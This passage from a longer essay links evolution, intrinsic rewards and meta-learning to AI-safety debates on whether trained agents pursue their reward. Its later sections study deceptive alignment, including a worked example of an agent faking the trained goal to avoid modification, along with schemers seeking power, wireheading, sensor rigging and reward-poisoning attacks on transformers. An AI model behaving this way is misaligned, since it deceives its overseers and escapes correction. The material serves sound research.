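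The robot could adapt without a reward because its inputs reflected what its legs were doing, and because its goal was the same in every life, so evolution could build that goal into the rules. If the experimenters had started scoring it for walking in the opposite direction, its inputs would not have changed and it would have kept walking the wrong way. Najarro and Risi suggest adding reward as an input so that such networks can adapt to new goals. Neither kind of network in their experiment had that input, so the results can't show how much it would have helped.

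The forager was in much the same position. She could adjust to an injured leg or an unfamiliar valley because she could sense both, but she could not adjust to a change in which foods were good for her descendants unless her body already reacted to the difference.

### Searching for the best reward

Selection also gave her an internal reward to learn from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked what reward a learner should have if the aim is to maximize its fitness, and they included fitness itself among the candidates. They define the best reward function for a given learner as

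$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h \mid r, E}\left[F(h)\right],$$

where $E$ is an environment, $h$ is the history of one life spent learning from reward $r$ in that environment, and $F(h)$ is the fitness achieved in that life. The search over $r$ is the outer loop and stands in for natural selection. The inner loop learns from $r$ alone.

In the first experiment, a simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differ from life to life. A meal satisfies the animal for one step and adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The animal learns by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring.

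Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The animals with this one achieved the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Many reward functions beat the best one based on fitness alone, which could distinguish only between hungry and not hungry. All the better ones punished thirst. Under a fitness-based reward, the animal has to discover that a drink matters because of a meal several steps later on the other side of the grid, whereas a penalty for thirst makes the drink rewarding at once.

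Fitness peaked when the thirst penalty reduced a hungry animal's reward by 0.04 per step. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the animals drank far more and didn't eat often enough.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, doubt that any such balance of rewards can fully capture a bodily need, because they argue that a drive works more like a minimum to satisfy than a quantity to maximize. Suppose that foraging all day brings 10 units of food and a 4 per cent risk of death, that resting brings neither, and that the animal can accept a risk of 2 per cent. It should forage half the time. But if it maximizes a single reward that each activity earns in proportion to the time spent on it, foraging half the time can never be the only best choice. Either one activity earns more and the animal should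 do only that, or both earn the same and every mixture is equally good.

The second experiment by Singh and colleagues produced something like play. Two boxes contain food, which escapes unless the animal eats it on the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first half of the animal's 20,000-step life, so it can't gain fitness in its youth. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than the alternatives, even when the box was empty. Animals with this reward spent their youth opening boxes and could feed as soon as food appeared. Animals with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

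The gap was far larger in an experiment from *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010). A simulated bird lives among three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. The bird can't see the worm until it gets there, and after each meal a new worm appears in one of the other two corridors. The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it, but the model includes only what the bird currently observes, so it can't represent that the bird has just found a corridor empty.

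| What the bird's reward was for | Average number of worms in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Worms only (fitness itself) | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Mostly actions it had not taken recently, partly worms | 408.7 |

The bird in the first row received its fitness exactly and immediately, and ate about one worm in its life. Its model kept predicting food where the bird had found some before, so the bird got stuck. The best reward made up for this by favouring whatever the bird hadn't done lately, which led it to search the corridors systematically. That reward still had to include something for eating, or the bird would have had no reason to eat the worms it found.

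The researchers included fitness itself among the candidate rewards and chose the one that produced the most fitness, so the winner could not have done worse than fitness. The informative results are how large its advantage was and under what conditions it appeared.

### When the advantage disappears

Animals with unlimited foresight would not need these proxies. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this by letting the bird see the worm and varying how many steps ahead it could plan. The worm was never more than eight steps away, so a bird that planned at least that far ahead did as well with fitness as with any other reward. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved randomly whatever its reward. For birds between these extremes, proxies helped a great deal. In some cases, a bird with the best proxy did at least as well as a bird that was rewarded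 with fitness and could plan two steps further.

A better memory would also reduce the need for a proxy. When Sorg and colleagues hid the worm again, the forgetful bird with the best proxy ate 0.075 worms per step in the long run. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked, and planned accordingly, ate 0.115. With the proxy, the forgetful bird therefore ate nearly two thirds as much as the bird with the better memory.

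In another world, the shortest route to the bird's food passed through a dark room, where the bird could not tell two positions apart. With fitness as its reward, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, and ate 0.014 worms per step. The best proxy reward penalized places where the bird's predictions were often wrong. With this reward, the bird walked around the room and ate 0.090 worms per step.

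Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the benefit of a separate reward shrinks as agents become less limited, and disappears for an agent without limits. The models of Samuelson and Swinkels imply the same for an animal that fully understands its world. A fitness-based reward can eventually lead to the best behaviour if life is long, the environment is stable and the learning method converges. But time is also a limit, because fitness depends on the animal's whole life, including the years of mistakes before it has learned.

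*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which a proxy becomes dangerous. In its model, a suitable proxy can improve on the present state if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the same proxy causes a catastrophe, unless the designers have specified the proxy with an astronomical amount of information. The theorem applies to agents that maximize the proxy, so little follows from it about a person who likes sugar and also has many other desires.

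A proxy also has to be good, and finding a good one takes a lot of computation. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that exhaustive search, the method used in the original experiments, does not scale, and that every reinforcement learning agent has some limits in practice. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) applied an evolutionary search to the video game Pong, but kept it manageable by allowing only eight reward signals. When the goal was to win, the signal that survived rewarded the agent whenever the ball was behind the opponent's paddle, which is almost the same as rewarding points, except that the reward lasts for more frames. When the goal was to lose, the search settled on no reward at all, because an agent that learns nothing loses anyway.

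In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) designed a proxy by hand, with less success. The agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for the task, they earned reward for relieving growing "needs" to see new views, pick things up and open doors. These needs hint at the solution, and when Metoyer controlled for the hints, the needs didn't improve exploration. They did harm when agents could relieve them directly without doing the task. So the success of the proxies that Singh and colleagues found is no reason to expect a plausible hand-designed proxy to work, because thousands of their other candidates did worse.

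### Rewards that count genes

Some simulations do give agents fitness as their reward, in a much fuller sense than a count of meals. In Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, agents on a grid gather food, reproduce and attack each other, and an agent's reward counts the living copies of its genes. If $k(g^i, g^j)$ is the fraction of genes that agents $i$ and $j$ have in common, and $\mathcal{A}_{t+1}$ is the set of agents alive at the next step, then agent $i$ receives

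$$r_t^i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}_{t+1}} k(g^i, g^j).$$

On its last step alive, it receives a final reward for all the copies that will exist after its death, with later copies discounted.

The final reward can make dying the better choice. Suppose an old agent can no longer reproduce and belongs to a family of five identical members. If it lives another ten steps, the family will have five members until then and four afterward. If it dies now and a young relative takes its food, the relative can have a child at once and the family will stay at five. With a discount factor of 0.9, dying now is worth $5/(1 - 0.9) = 50$, while living on is worth $50 - 0.9^{10}/(1 - 0.9) \approx 46.5$.

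Abrantes and colleagues saw agents go through four stages in a world where offspring are exact copies of their parent. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. As they got better at finding food, they began to reproduce, and violence within families peaked. They then learned to recognize and spare their kin, and lifespans peaked. Finally, old infertile agents let younger relatives kill and eat them without fighting back. Lifespans fell, but the population grew. This doesn't show that the agents aimed to spread their genes, since training could have strengthened each habit without producing that aim.

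The researchers also evolved agents with a conventional evolutionary algorithm, which scored each policy by the size of its family. These agents formed smaller populations, and when they shared a world with agents trained by reinforcement learning, their families quickly died out. Reinforcement learning used the reward from every step of an agent's life, while the evolutionary algorithm used only an overall score. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the evolutionary algorithm was not designed for worlds in which rivals are also improving.

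To provide this reward, the designers had to compare genomes, count the whole population at every step and estimate how many copies would exist after an agent's death, based on the expected future rewards of its surviving relatives. Abrantes and colleagues describe their reward as "given by God" and therefore possible only in a simulation. They also gave each agent inputs that no forager had, including its kinship with each neighbour and the size of its own family. When offspring are exact copies, family size equals the basic form of the agent's last reward, so these agents could also see their reward.

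Even this reward differs from biological fitness. It counts copies of genes, whereas selection favours genes that increase their share of the population. When food is limited, more copies usually mean a larger share, because a growing family leaves less for its rivals. The designers also added discounting, without which the final reward could be infinite.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, built a simpler reward that is closer to Hamilton's definition. Each agent receives its own payoff plus everyone else's, weighted by genetic similarity $h$:

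$$r_i^* = r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} h(g_i, g_j)\, r_j.$$

The agents play the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by $c$ and raises the other player's by $b$, so a selfish player should never cooperate. Under the inclusive reward, cooperating changes a player's reward by $hb - c$, so a player gains by cooperating when $hb > c$. This condition is Hamilton's rule with $h$ in place of relatedness.

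Rosseau and colleagues created 64 agents, one for each combination of six genes with two variants each. An agent could recognize each of its opponents but could not see the opponents' genes. If $c$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, an agent should cooperate with an opponent that shares at least four of its six genes and defect against one that shares two. The agents learned this pattern with the inclusive reward, and they all defected without it. They learned whom to help from the reward alone, much as a forager could learn to favour certain people without knowing why this benefited her genes.

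Hamilton's rule follows directly from the reward formula, so the experiment shows that simple learners can find the best response to this reward. It doesn't show that cooperation arises without it. The similarity measure also counts genes shared by chance. Two agents from this population share three of their six genes this way on average, so an average stranger counts for as much as a full sibling does in Hamilton's sum. Biologists usually measure relatedness relative to the population average, which would give the stranger a weight of zero. The agents also received each payoff immediately, so they never had to wait years to learn whether their help had worked.

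### What a reading of fitness would have been worth

The bird whose reward was fitness itself received an exact, immediate signal, yet it starved and did worse than a bird that moved at random. This is strong evidence that hiding fitness was not the forager's main handicap. A forager rewarded only for births would have had less to learn from than the bird did, because births are rare and come long after the meals that made them possible. Hunger, thirst and curiosity were better rewards than fitness for learning within one lifetime, in the kind of world that selection had fitted them to.

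The reward given to the agents of Abrantes and colleagues worked well because the designers turned fitness into a timely, detailed signal that included an estimate of the future. Nature could not supply such a signal, and hunger is a crude substitute, so these agents are not a counterexample.

Not seeing their fitness became a handicap for organisms when the world changed and proxies such as sweetness stopped tracking it. Even then, counting her descendants would have helped a forager little, because one lifetime has too few births to correct a taste. A network playing a slot machine can correct itself much more easily because it receives a payout after every pull.

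## Whether reading a reward amounts to wanting it

A network that changes arms when its payouts fall may want payouts, or it may only be using them as evidence about the machine. Writers on AI safety have argued over which description is right, mostly without experiments that could tell them apart.

### What a reward does to the weights

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it and does not by itself become the agent's goal. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods. These methods adjust a policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely, without a model that predicts what the world will do next. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the weights after an action $a$ by

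$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely, and the reward $r$ and the step size $\alpha$ scale the change. For example, suppose a network has no inputs and a single weight $\theta$, and pulls the left arm of a slot machine with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If $\theta$ starts at 0, the network pulls left half the time. With $\alpha = 1$, a payout of 1 on the left raises that probability to 0.62, and a second raises it to 0.71. The network is now more likely to pull the left arm, but nothing inside it represents a payout.

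A more capable network might represent its reward. Turner illustrates this possibility with a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot has mostly been processing information about rubbish and bins, and the update strengthens those computations. Later it may learn that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since training has never strengthened decisions aimed at getting the button pressed. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

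Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not eventually produce an agent that seeks reward, because training selects equally for whatever always accompanies the reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching the one red object in a room, training for reward also selects for reaching red things. Some algorithms have been proven to converge on the policy with the highest reward, but Turner replies that these proofs assume exploration no real agent could carry out, since an agent that tried every action would soon kill itself.

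Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagrees in a comment on the essay. He argues that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so gradient training will favour the first approach. Steve Byrnes replies that an agent may come to like the task first, while completing it is still what gets rewarded, and may then avoid experiences that would change what it likes. Byrnes would soften the thesis to say that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward, which is easier to defend but leaves open how often they will.

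Turner also concedes that if an agent trains on many kinds of task, every task might strengthen thinking about reward, while only maze tasks would strengthen thinking about mazes. Turner adds that such training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. The concession still matters for memory-based meta-learners, because they train on many tasks by design and have the reward among their inputs.

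### A network that switches arms

Critics of Turner's thesis have used meta-learning to argue that it fails even within its stated scope. Wang and colleagues trained their slot-machine network with a policy gradient method, so the thesis should cover it.

The critics compare two networks. The one without memory or inputs learns to always pull the left arm, which gives reward. The experimenters then stop training and swap the arms, and the network keeps pulling left although it no longer gets any reward. Resuming training may correct this only slowly, because under the simple rule above a reward of zero changes no weights. A network that pulls left 99 times in 100 therefore learns only from its rare pulls on the right. The critics accept that reward is not this network's goal.

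By contrast, a recurrent network that receives its past rewards pulls the wrong arm a few times, perhaps five, after the arms' rewards are swapped, and then changes to the right one even though its weights are frozen. The critics conclude that a training procedure with no goal of its own has built an inner algorithm that does optimize reward. They add that evolution cannot plan either, yet it produced people who plan how to win at Go.

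Five losses in a row is a reasonable point at which to switch arms. Suppose the arms pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and swap probabilities on average once in a thousand pulls. After a long run of wins on the left arm, an ideal reasoner would put the chance that it is now the bad arm at about 0.1 per cent. Each loss multiplies the odds by four, so the chance rises to about 0.5, 2.5, 10, 30 and then 63 per cent. The reasoner should switch after the fifth loss, when the left arm is more likely to be bad than good.

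The calculation also shows that the network needs both a reward input and training in which the arms swap. If the arms had never swapped, the network would not have needed to learn what a run of losses means, because it could have earned the maximum by ignoring its reward and always pulling left, as the memoryless network did.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that received its past reward as an observation. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. During training, a partner bot that knew the order often led the way. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe the penalties throughout. It scored far lower than an agent moving at random.

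Following the partner had always worked in training, so the agent had little need to check its reward. It didn't even use the reward as a warning, which makes it a clear counterexample to the idea that a network will pursue its reward because it can see the reward. Shah and colleagues mention training with a wider range of partners as a possible remedy.

The critics are right that a policy gradient method can produce a network that responds to reward while its weights are fixed, and that the training procedure's lack of aims doesn't mean the trained network has none. But their example doesn't show that the network's goal is reward. As they note, once the network has solved the task, a short rule could replace it: keep pulling the same arm if recent rewards add up to more than some threshold, and otherwise change arms. This rule would also switch after a swap, yet it doesn't seem to want anything.

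### Three places for the goal

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) offer a stricter idea of a goal in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans or actions for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone doesn't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. A trained network that is an optimizer in this sense is a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective may differ from the one used to train it.

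If such a network trains for long enough on varied tasks, it must come to do what the training reward favours. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three ways this could happen, which can be illustrated with a robot that earns reward for picking ripe fruit and sees the reward on a display.

- **Internalization.** Training writes the objective into the network. The robot wants ripe fruit, and would go on picking it if the display began to pay for stones.
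- **Pointing.** The robot learns from its inputs what earns reward, and its objective refers to whatever that turns out to be. If the display began to pay for stones, it would collect stones. Hubinger and colleagues call this corrigible alignment.
- **Deception.** The robot wants something else, such as to sit in the shade. It picks fruit because it expects that a low score would lead training to change what it wants.

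A small example shows how an agent could benefit from deception. The agent wants to reach corner B of a grid, but training rewards corner A. It will run five times, and training can change it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B immediately, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. This plan makes sense only if the agent's objective extends beyond the next update, it knows roughly what training rewards, and it expects the threat of change to end. Nothing suggests that the slot-machine network meets any of these conditions.

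Whether an agent can read its reward affects which of these outcomes is likely. A network that internalizes the objective must store all of it, while one that points to the objective, or only pretends to share it, can get part of the description from its inputs. Hubinger and colleagues note that early humans could not have inferred from their senses that DNA existed, so a desire to spread it would have required an inborn model of DNA. A displayed reward puts the relevant number directly into the input. But looking up the objective takes computation in every run, which favours internalization when time is short.

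A meta-learner's tasks rule out the simplest internalized goals. A desire for the left arm would be useless, because left is the bad arm half the time. The network needs a more general goal, such as "pull the arm that gives more reward".

Pointing to a display is ambiguous, however. The robot's objective might refer to the number shown or to what it is supposed to measure. Both interpretations lead to the same actions as long as the display is accurate.

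### Changing the display

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a test that bears on these outcomes. Experimenters train an agent that can see its reward, then change the displayed reward to see which reward the agent follows. The agent needs memory to track its total reward, and one comparison group never sees a reward.

In a comment under the post, Hubinger predicted that an agent that has purely internalized its objective would either keep optimizing the old reward and do badly on the new one, or do badly on both. An agent that purely models its objective would do badly on the old reward and well on the new one. Hubinger made no separate prediction for deception, and it is hard to see how the test could identify it. A deceptive agent that thought it was still in training would follow the new display, just as an agent that models its objective would. If it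 thought training was over, it would pursue its own goal, and might look like an agent that had internalized a slightly wrong objective.

Nobody appears to have published results from this test, although Hubinger invited anyone interested to run it. We can work out what would happen in the ten-pull task, where the arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

Suppose that after training the experimenters invert the display, so that a real payout of 1 appears as 0 and a real payout of 0 appears as 1. Consider the policy that stays after a win and switches after a loss. On the good arm it now sees a loss with probability 0.8 and leaves. On the bad arm it sees a win with probability 0.8 and stays. After the first pull it is therefore on the bad arm 80 per cent of the time, and its real earnings per pull are 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Over the lifetime it really earns

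$$0.5 + 9 \times 0.32 = 3.38,$$

while the display adds up to 6.62, the same total as before the change.

| Policy, with the display inverted | Total on the display | Real total |
|---|---|---|
| Guess every time | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Stay after a displayed win, switch after a displayed loss | 6.62 | 3.38 |
| Pull the arm that all the displayed payouts favour | 7.21 | 2.79 |

The stay-or-switch policy drops the old reward and follows the new one, so by Hubinger's criterion it counts as an agent whose objective refers to the reward display. But the policy is a reflex that stores only one pull and its payout. It doesn't compare plans or represent an objective, so it isn't an optimizer under the definition given by Hubinger and colleagues.

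The third row of the table is no easier to interpret. An agent that cared only about the real payouts, and trusted the display to report them, would follow this policy, and so would an agent that cared only about the number on the display. Both would lose even more real reward than the reflex does. The test can show that an agent relies on its displayed reward, but not whether it wants that reward or uses it as evidence of the real payouts.

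Hubinger's other outcome, in which the agent stays with the old reward, can't occur here. The agent can detect the real rewards only through the display, so an agent that wanted them would have no other way to find them. The test could show more in a world where the agent can see the rewarded object, such as the fruit. An agent that kept picking fruit after the display began to show reward for stones would at least not be following the display. One that switched to stones might want a high reading, or might have concluded that collecting stones was now its task.

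### False rewards in practice

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) ran the closest published experiment, in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*. They describe it as the first study, to their knowledge, of false rewards in meta-reinforcement learning. Their decision-pretrained transformer played five-armed slot machines for 500 pulls with its weights fixed. An attacking program, trained to reduce the model's real earnings, could change the reward shown to the model on 40 per cent of the pulls.

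The researchers measured regret, which is how much less the model actually earned than it would have from the best arm. Guessing on these machines would give a regret of about 167.

| Player | Regret with true rewards | Regret under trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 11.5 | 55 to 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 90 to 106 |
| Transformer with further training on false rewards | 13.0 | 24 to 30 |

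The false rewards substantially misled the ordinary transformer, although its training had selected it only for naming the best arm, not for earning reward. They misled Thompson sampling even more, though that hand-written procedure uses rewards only to estimate how good each arm is. Both results support the point from the ten-pull task that an agent can follow a false display simply because it believes the display.

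In the further training, Sasnauskas and colleagues showed the transformer corrupted records, with the truly best arm as the target. It learned to discount suspicious rewards, though it did slightly worse when the rewards were true. The protection was limited, since regret rose above 80 when the attackers could adapt to the model's choices during play. But a network can evidently learn how far to trust its reward, as it might with any unreliable instrument.

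### A choice that would separate them

To tell whether an agent wants the display or uses it, we have to let the agent improve the display without improving what the display measures. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagined a device that allows this, the delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to change anything that comes through.

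They considered four idealized agents. One that maximizes its reward will set the box to report the highest reward forever, once it is confident enough that the box exists. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and it expects 0.8 per step without the box, they argue that it will use the box by the time its confidence exceeds $1/(2 - 0.8)$, or 83 per cent. An agent that tries to predict its inputs will also use the box, to make them predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge will not use it consistently, because it can learn little about the world from a box that it has programmed itself.

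The fourth agent seeks a goal, which Ring and Orseau define in terms of what the agent observes, so it will use the box to fake the observations. An agent can therefore be indifferent to reward and still prefer faked observations to actually reaching its goal.

A milder version would work with the slot machine. Real coins would fall into a tray the agent can see, and a third lever would make the display read 1 without dropping a coin. An agent that wants a high reading should pull this lever all ten times, which would give a displayed total of 10 but no coins. An agent that wants coins should ignore the lever and, with the best policy, collect about 7.21 coins on average.

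Only the agent's choice before its first pull of the third lever is informative, because the stay-or-switch reflex would also stay on that lever forever if it ever landed there. The agent must therefore already know what the lever does from some source other than the display. The lever also can't appear in training, or the outer loop will teach the agent to pull it or avoid it, depending on whether training counts coins or readings. The slot-machine network can't learn about a lever it has never pulled, so the test needs an agent that can work out how unfamiliar devices behave.

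It also needs an agent that can doubt its reward, as a result by Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, makes clear. They designed an agent that treats reward purely as evidence. It assumes that some true utility function $u$ says how good each state of the world is, and it uses the reward $r$ to learn which function that is. In slightly simplified notation, it values an action $a$ at

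$$V(a) = \sum_{s,r} P(s, r \mid a)\,\bar{u}(s, r).$$

Here $P$ is the probability it gives to reaching state $s$ and seeing reward $r$ there. The term $\bar{u}(s, r)$ is how good it would then believe the state to be, averaged over the utility functions it still thinks possible. After seeing $r$ in state $s$, it keeps only the utility functions that give $s$ the value $r$. The average is therefore $r$ itself, and the formula reduces to

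$$V(a) = \sum_{s,r} P(s, r \mid a)\,r,$$

which is just the expected reward. This agent was meant to care about the world, yet it ranks every action exactly as a reward maximizer would. If it can fix its sensor at the maximum, it expects to see the maximum and to conclude that the world has become as good as possible.

Everitt and Hutter fix the agent by forbidding any action for which the probability of seeing a reward differs from the probability that the reward is deserved, according to the agent's beliefs about utility. Suppose the agent is certain that a state with a rigged sensor will show a reward of 1, but believes there is only an even chance that the state deserves 1. The rule forbids the action that leads to that state. They compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Seeing milk inside should tell you that there is milk, but deciding to look should not, and holding a picture of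 milk in front of your eyes doesn't help you find out. They prove that an agent following this rule values states of the world by its current beliefs about utility and has no incentive to rig the sensor. The proof covers only a single action and a single reward, and they leave open how to give an agent suitable beliefs about utility.

The distinction between treating a reward as evidence and treating it as a goal therefore depends on what the agent can represent. An agent that never considers that its reward might be false will act as if it wanted the reading, whatever its designers intended. There may be no fact about whether the slot-machine network wants its payouts or only learns from them, because nothing it can represent or do would distinguish the two.

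### Is it just another observation?

Some researchers think others are making too much of an elementary point. When an agent can't see everything that matters, its best policy depends on its history, and at a slot machine that history includes rewards. On this view, the reward a meta-learner receives is another input, the same kind of information as the position of a wall.

This is largely correct as an account of how such a network learns. If the experimenters had inverted the display from the start of training and kept counting the real payouts, a display of 0 would have meant a win. A network that learned to stay after 0 and switch after 1 would have earned 6.62, and one that used all the evidence would have earned 7.21, the same amounts as in the original version. These networks would have had the same information as the originals and chosen the same arms, but they would have favoured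 arms that gave low readings. A high number on the display therefore doesn't attract a network by itself. Its effect on the network's choices comes from training.

The Bayes-optimal behaviour that Mikulik and colleagues found in trained networks fits this view too. But a Bayes-optimal agent has both beliefs and a rule for choosing, which is to maximize expected reward. In the ten-pull task, training can compress both into "pull the arm with the better record". We can describe the result as a belief and a habit or as a desire for reward, since the choices fit either.

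In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) apply the same idea to the designer's intentions. Their agent treats its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The agent acts cautiously in unfamiliar surroundings, because the reward function is weaker evidence there. The researchers had to build this way of interpreting reward into the agent, though, and a network that merely receives a reward has no built-in reason to interpret it this way.

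The view leaves out how the displayed reward relates to training. The position of a wall helps in some mazes but is irrelevant at a slot machine, and sweetness tracks the reward only until the fruit changes. The displayed reward is the only input that matches the training reward in every task the network meets. If training produces a network that pursues one of its inputs for its own sake, the displayed reward is the most likely candidate, because pursuing it would have worked in every task. No forager before Darwin had such an input to pursue, and people since then have had only a theory of fitness.

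## When training favours reasoning about the score

Language models, like people since Darwin, can know about their score without being able to see it. After training a model to predict text, developers usually put it through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each answer. The grader can be a program, a person or another model. For coding, it is often a set of tests that the code must pass. For conversation, it is often a reward model, a network trained to imitate human ratings. In standard training, the score goes only to the training procedure, not to the model.

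The model can still work out much about the scoring from the task itself. A request for a short function with three worked examples looks like a task with hidden tests, and a capable model can guess what those tests check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model a *reward-seeker* to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model may therefore be a reward-seeker when coding but not in conversation. The definition covers models that want reward for its own sake and those that want it as a means to something else.

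### Motives that earn the same reward

Training can strengthen a motive only through the behaviour it produces. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, build a general account of AI motives on this point. Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. Whatever thinking leads to high reward gains influence over the model's later behaviour, including its behaviour once people are using it. Very different motives could do equally well:

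| What the model seeks | Why this earns high reward | What the model might do after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, or being kept and used | Training selects for this or something very close to it | Keep doing whatever seems likely to earn reward |
| Something it can get only if developers keep it, such as power years later | It has to get through training first | Try to gain power |
| Many narrower things, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | Each habit suits some tasks, and together they cover all of them | Depends on the habits |

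Mallen and Shlegeris call these models fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges. A human fitness-seeker would want as many descendants as possible. A lord who wants heirs only so that his family keeps its land would be a schemer. Most people are kludges, who like sweet food, sex, company and their own children.

The motive the developers intended may earn less reward than any of these. If one of the tests contains a mistake, a model that aims only to write correct code will fail it and miss the reward that a model aiming to pass the tests would get.

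Several motives earn the maximum reward, so other factors must determine which one training produces. A single aim that covers every task may take fewer weights to store than many separate habits, and it also works on unfamiliar tasks. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which might favour schemers. But a schemer has to work out why reward serves its goal, and training may remove this extra step because it doesn't improve the score. Habits are quick, and they may be enough if the developers use only a few kinds of reward. Mallen and Shlegeris also expect habits learned from the text a model first trains on to persist, because many models finish training without ever trying exploits that would have raised their reward.

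Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a small model to show that the starting mix of motives can matter even when two of them earn the same reward. Suppose a language model fails a task in 80 per cent of its attempts, succeeds in 12 per cent because it wants to help the user, and succeeds in 8 per cent because it wants the reward. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the average reward is 0.2. Training strengthens each motive in proportion to how often it occurs, multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. This product is 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096 for the wish to help and 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064 for the wish for reward. The more common motive gains more, so its lead grows. If the two percentages were swapped, the wish for reward would extend its lead instead, and the developers would see the same rise in the success rate.

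To tell the motives apart, developers need a situation in which those motives lead to different choices. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's account, describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training in a sealed-off environment. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even though this reveals its motive. A model that wants people to keep using it should decline, and so should a schemer.

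However, a model may not believe the offer, and developers who train it to pass such tests may only teach it to distrust them. Selecting against models that fail could also leave developers with models whose motives are harder to notice. Redwood Research's later post *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers fitness-seekers more likely than classic schemers and easier to defend against at first, but still enormously dangerous once they are far more capable than people.

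### How reasoning about reward could spread

Turner conceded that training on many kinds of task might strengthen thinking about reward, since this is useful in all of them. *Physics of RL* (2026) turns this idea into a mathematical model. Let $p$ be the fraction of attempts in which a language model reasons about its reward and acts on that reasoning. Let $a$ be its average reward in those attempts and $b$ its average reward in the rest. Its expected reward is then

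$$R = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

The post calls $b$ the local skill because it comes from habits that may work on one kind of task but not others. A model could in principle do perfectly with local skill alone, by memorizing a good action for every training task.

As with the two-armed slot machine, we can write the probability as $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and let training adjust $z$. Training that follows the gradient of $R$ changes $z$ at the rate

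$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \alpha\,p(1-p)(a-b),$$

where $\alpha$ measures how readily the model learns. Reasoning about reward becomes more common if it earns more than the local habits do, that is, if $a$ is greater than $b$. When $p$ is small, the factor $p(1-p)$ makes the growth very slow, because training can only strengthen what the model actually tries.

Reasoning about reward and local habits both improve with use. A model that seldom reasons about reward gets little practice at it, but it practises its local habits in nearly every attempt. Reasoning about reward therefore has to become common before the habits improve enough to bring $a - b$ to zero.

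Suppose, for example, that $a$ is 0.9, $b$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, and that the model starts by reasoning about reward in 1 per cent of its attempts. If the gap between $a$ and $b$ stayed at 0.4, $p$ would take about 5,400 steps to reach one half, and nearly half of those steps would be needed to get from 1 to 2 per cent. Starting from 0.1 per cent, it would take about 51,000 steps. But if the local habits close the gap after 500 steps, the model that started at 1 per cent will have reached only 1.1 per cent, and training will no longer push $p$ up.

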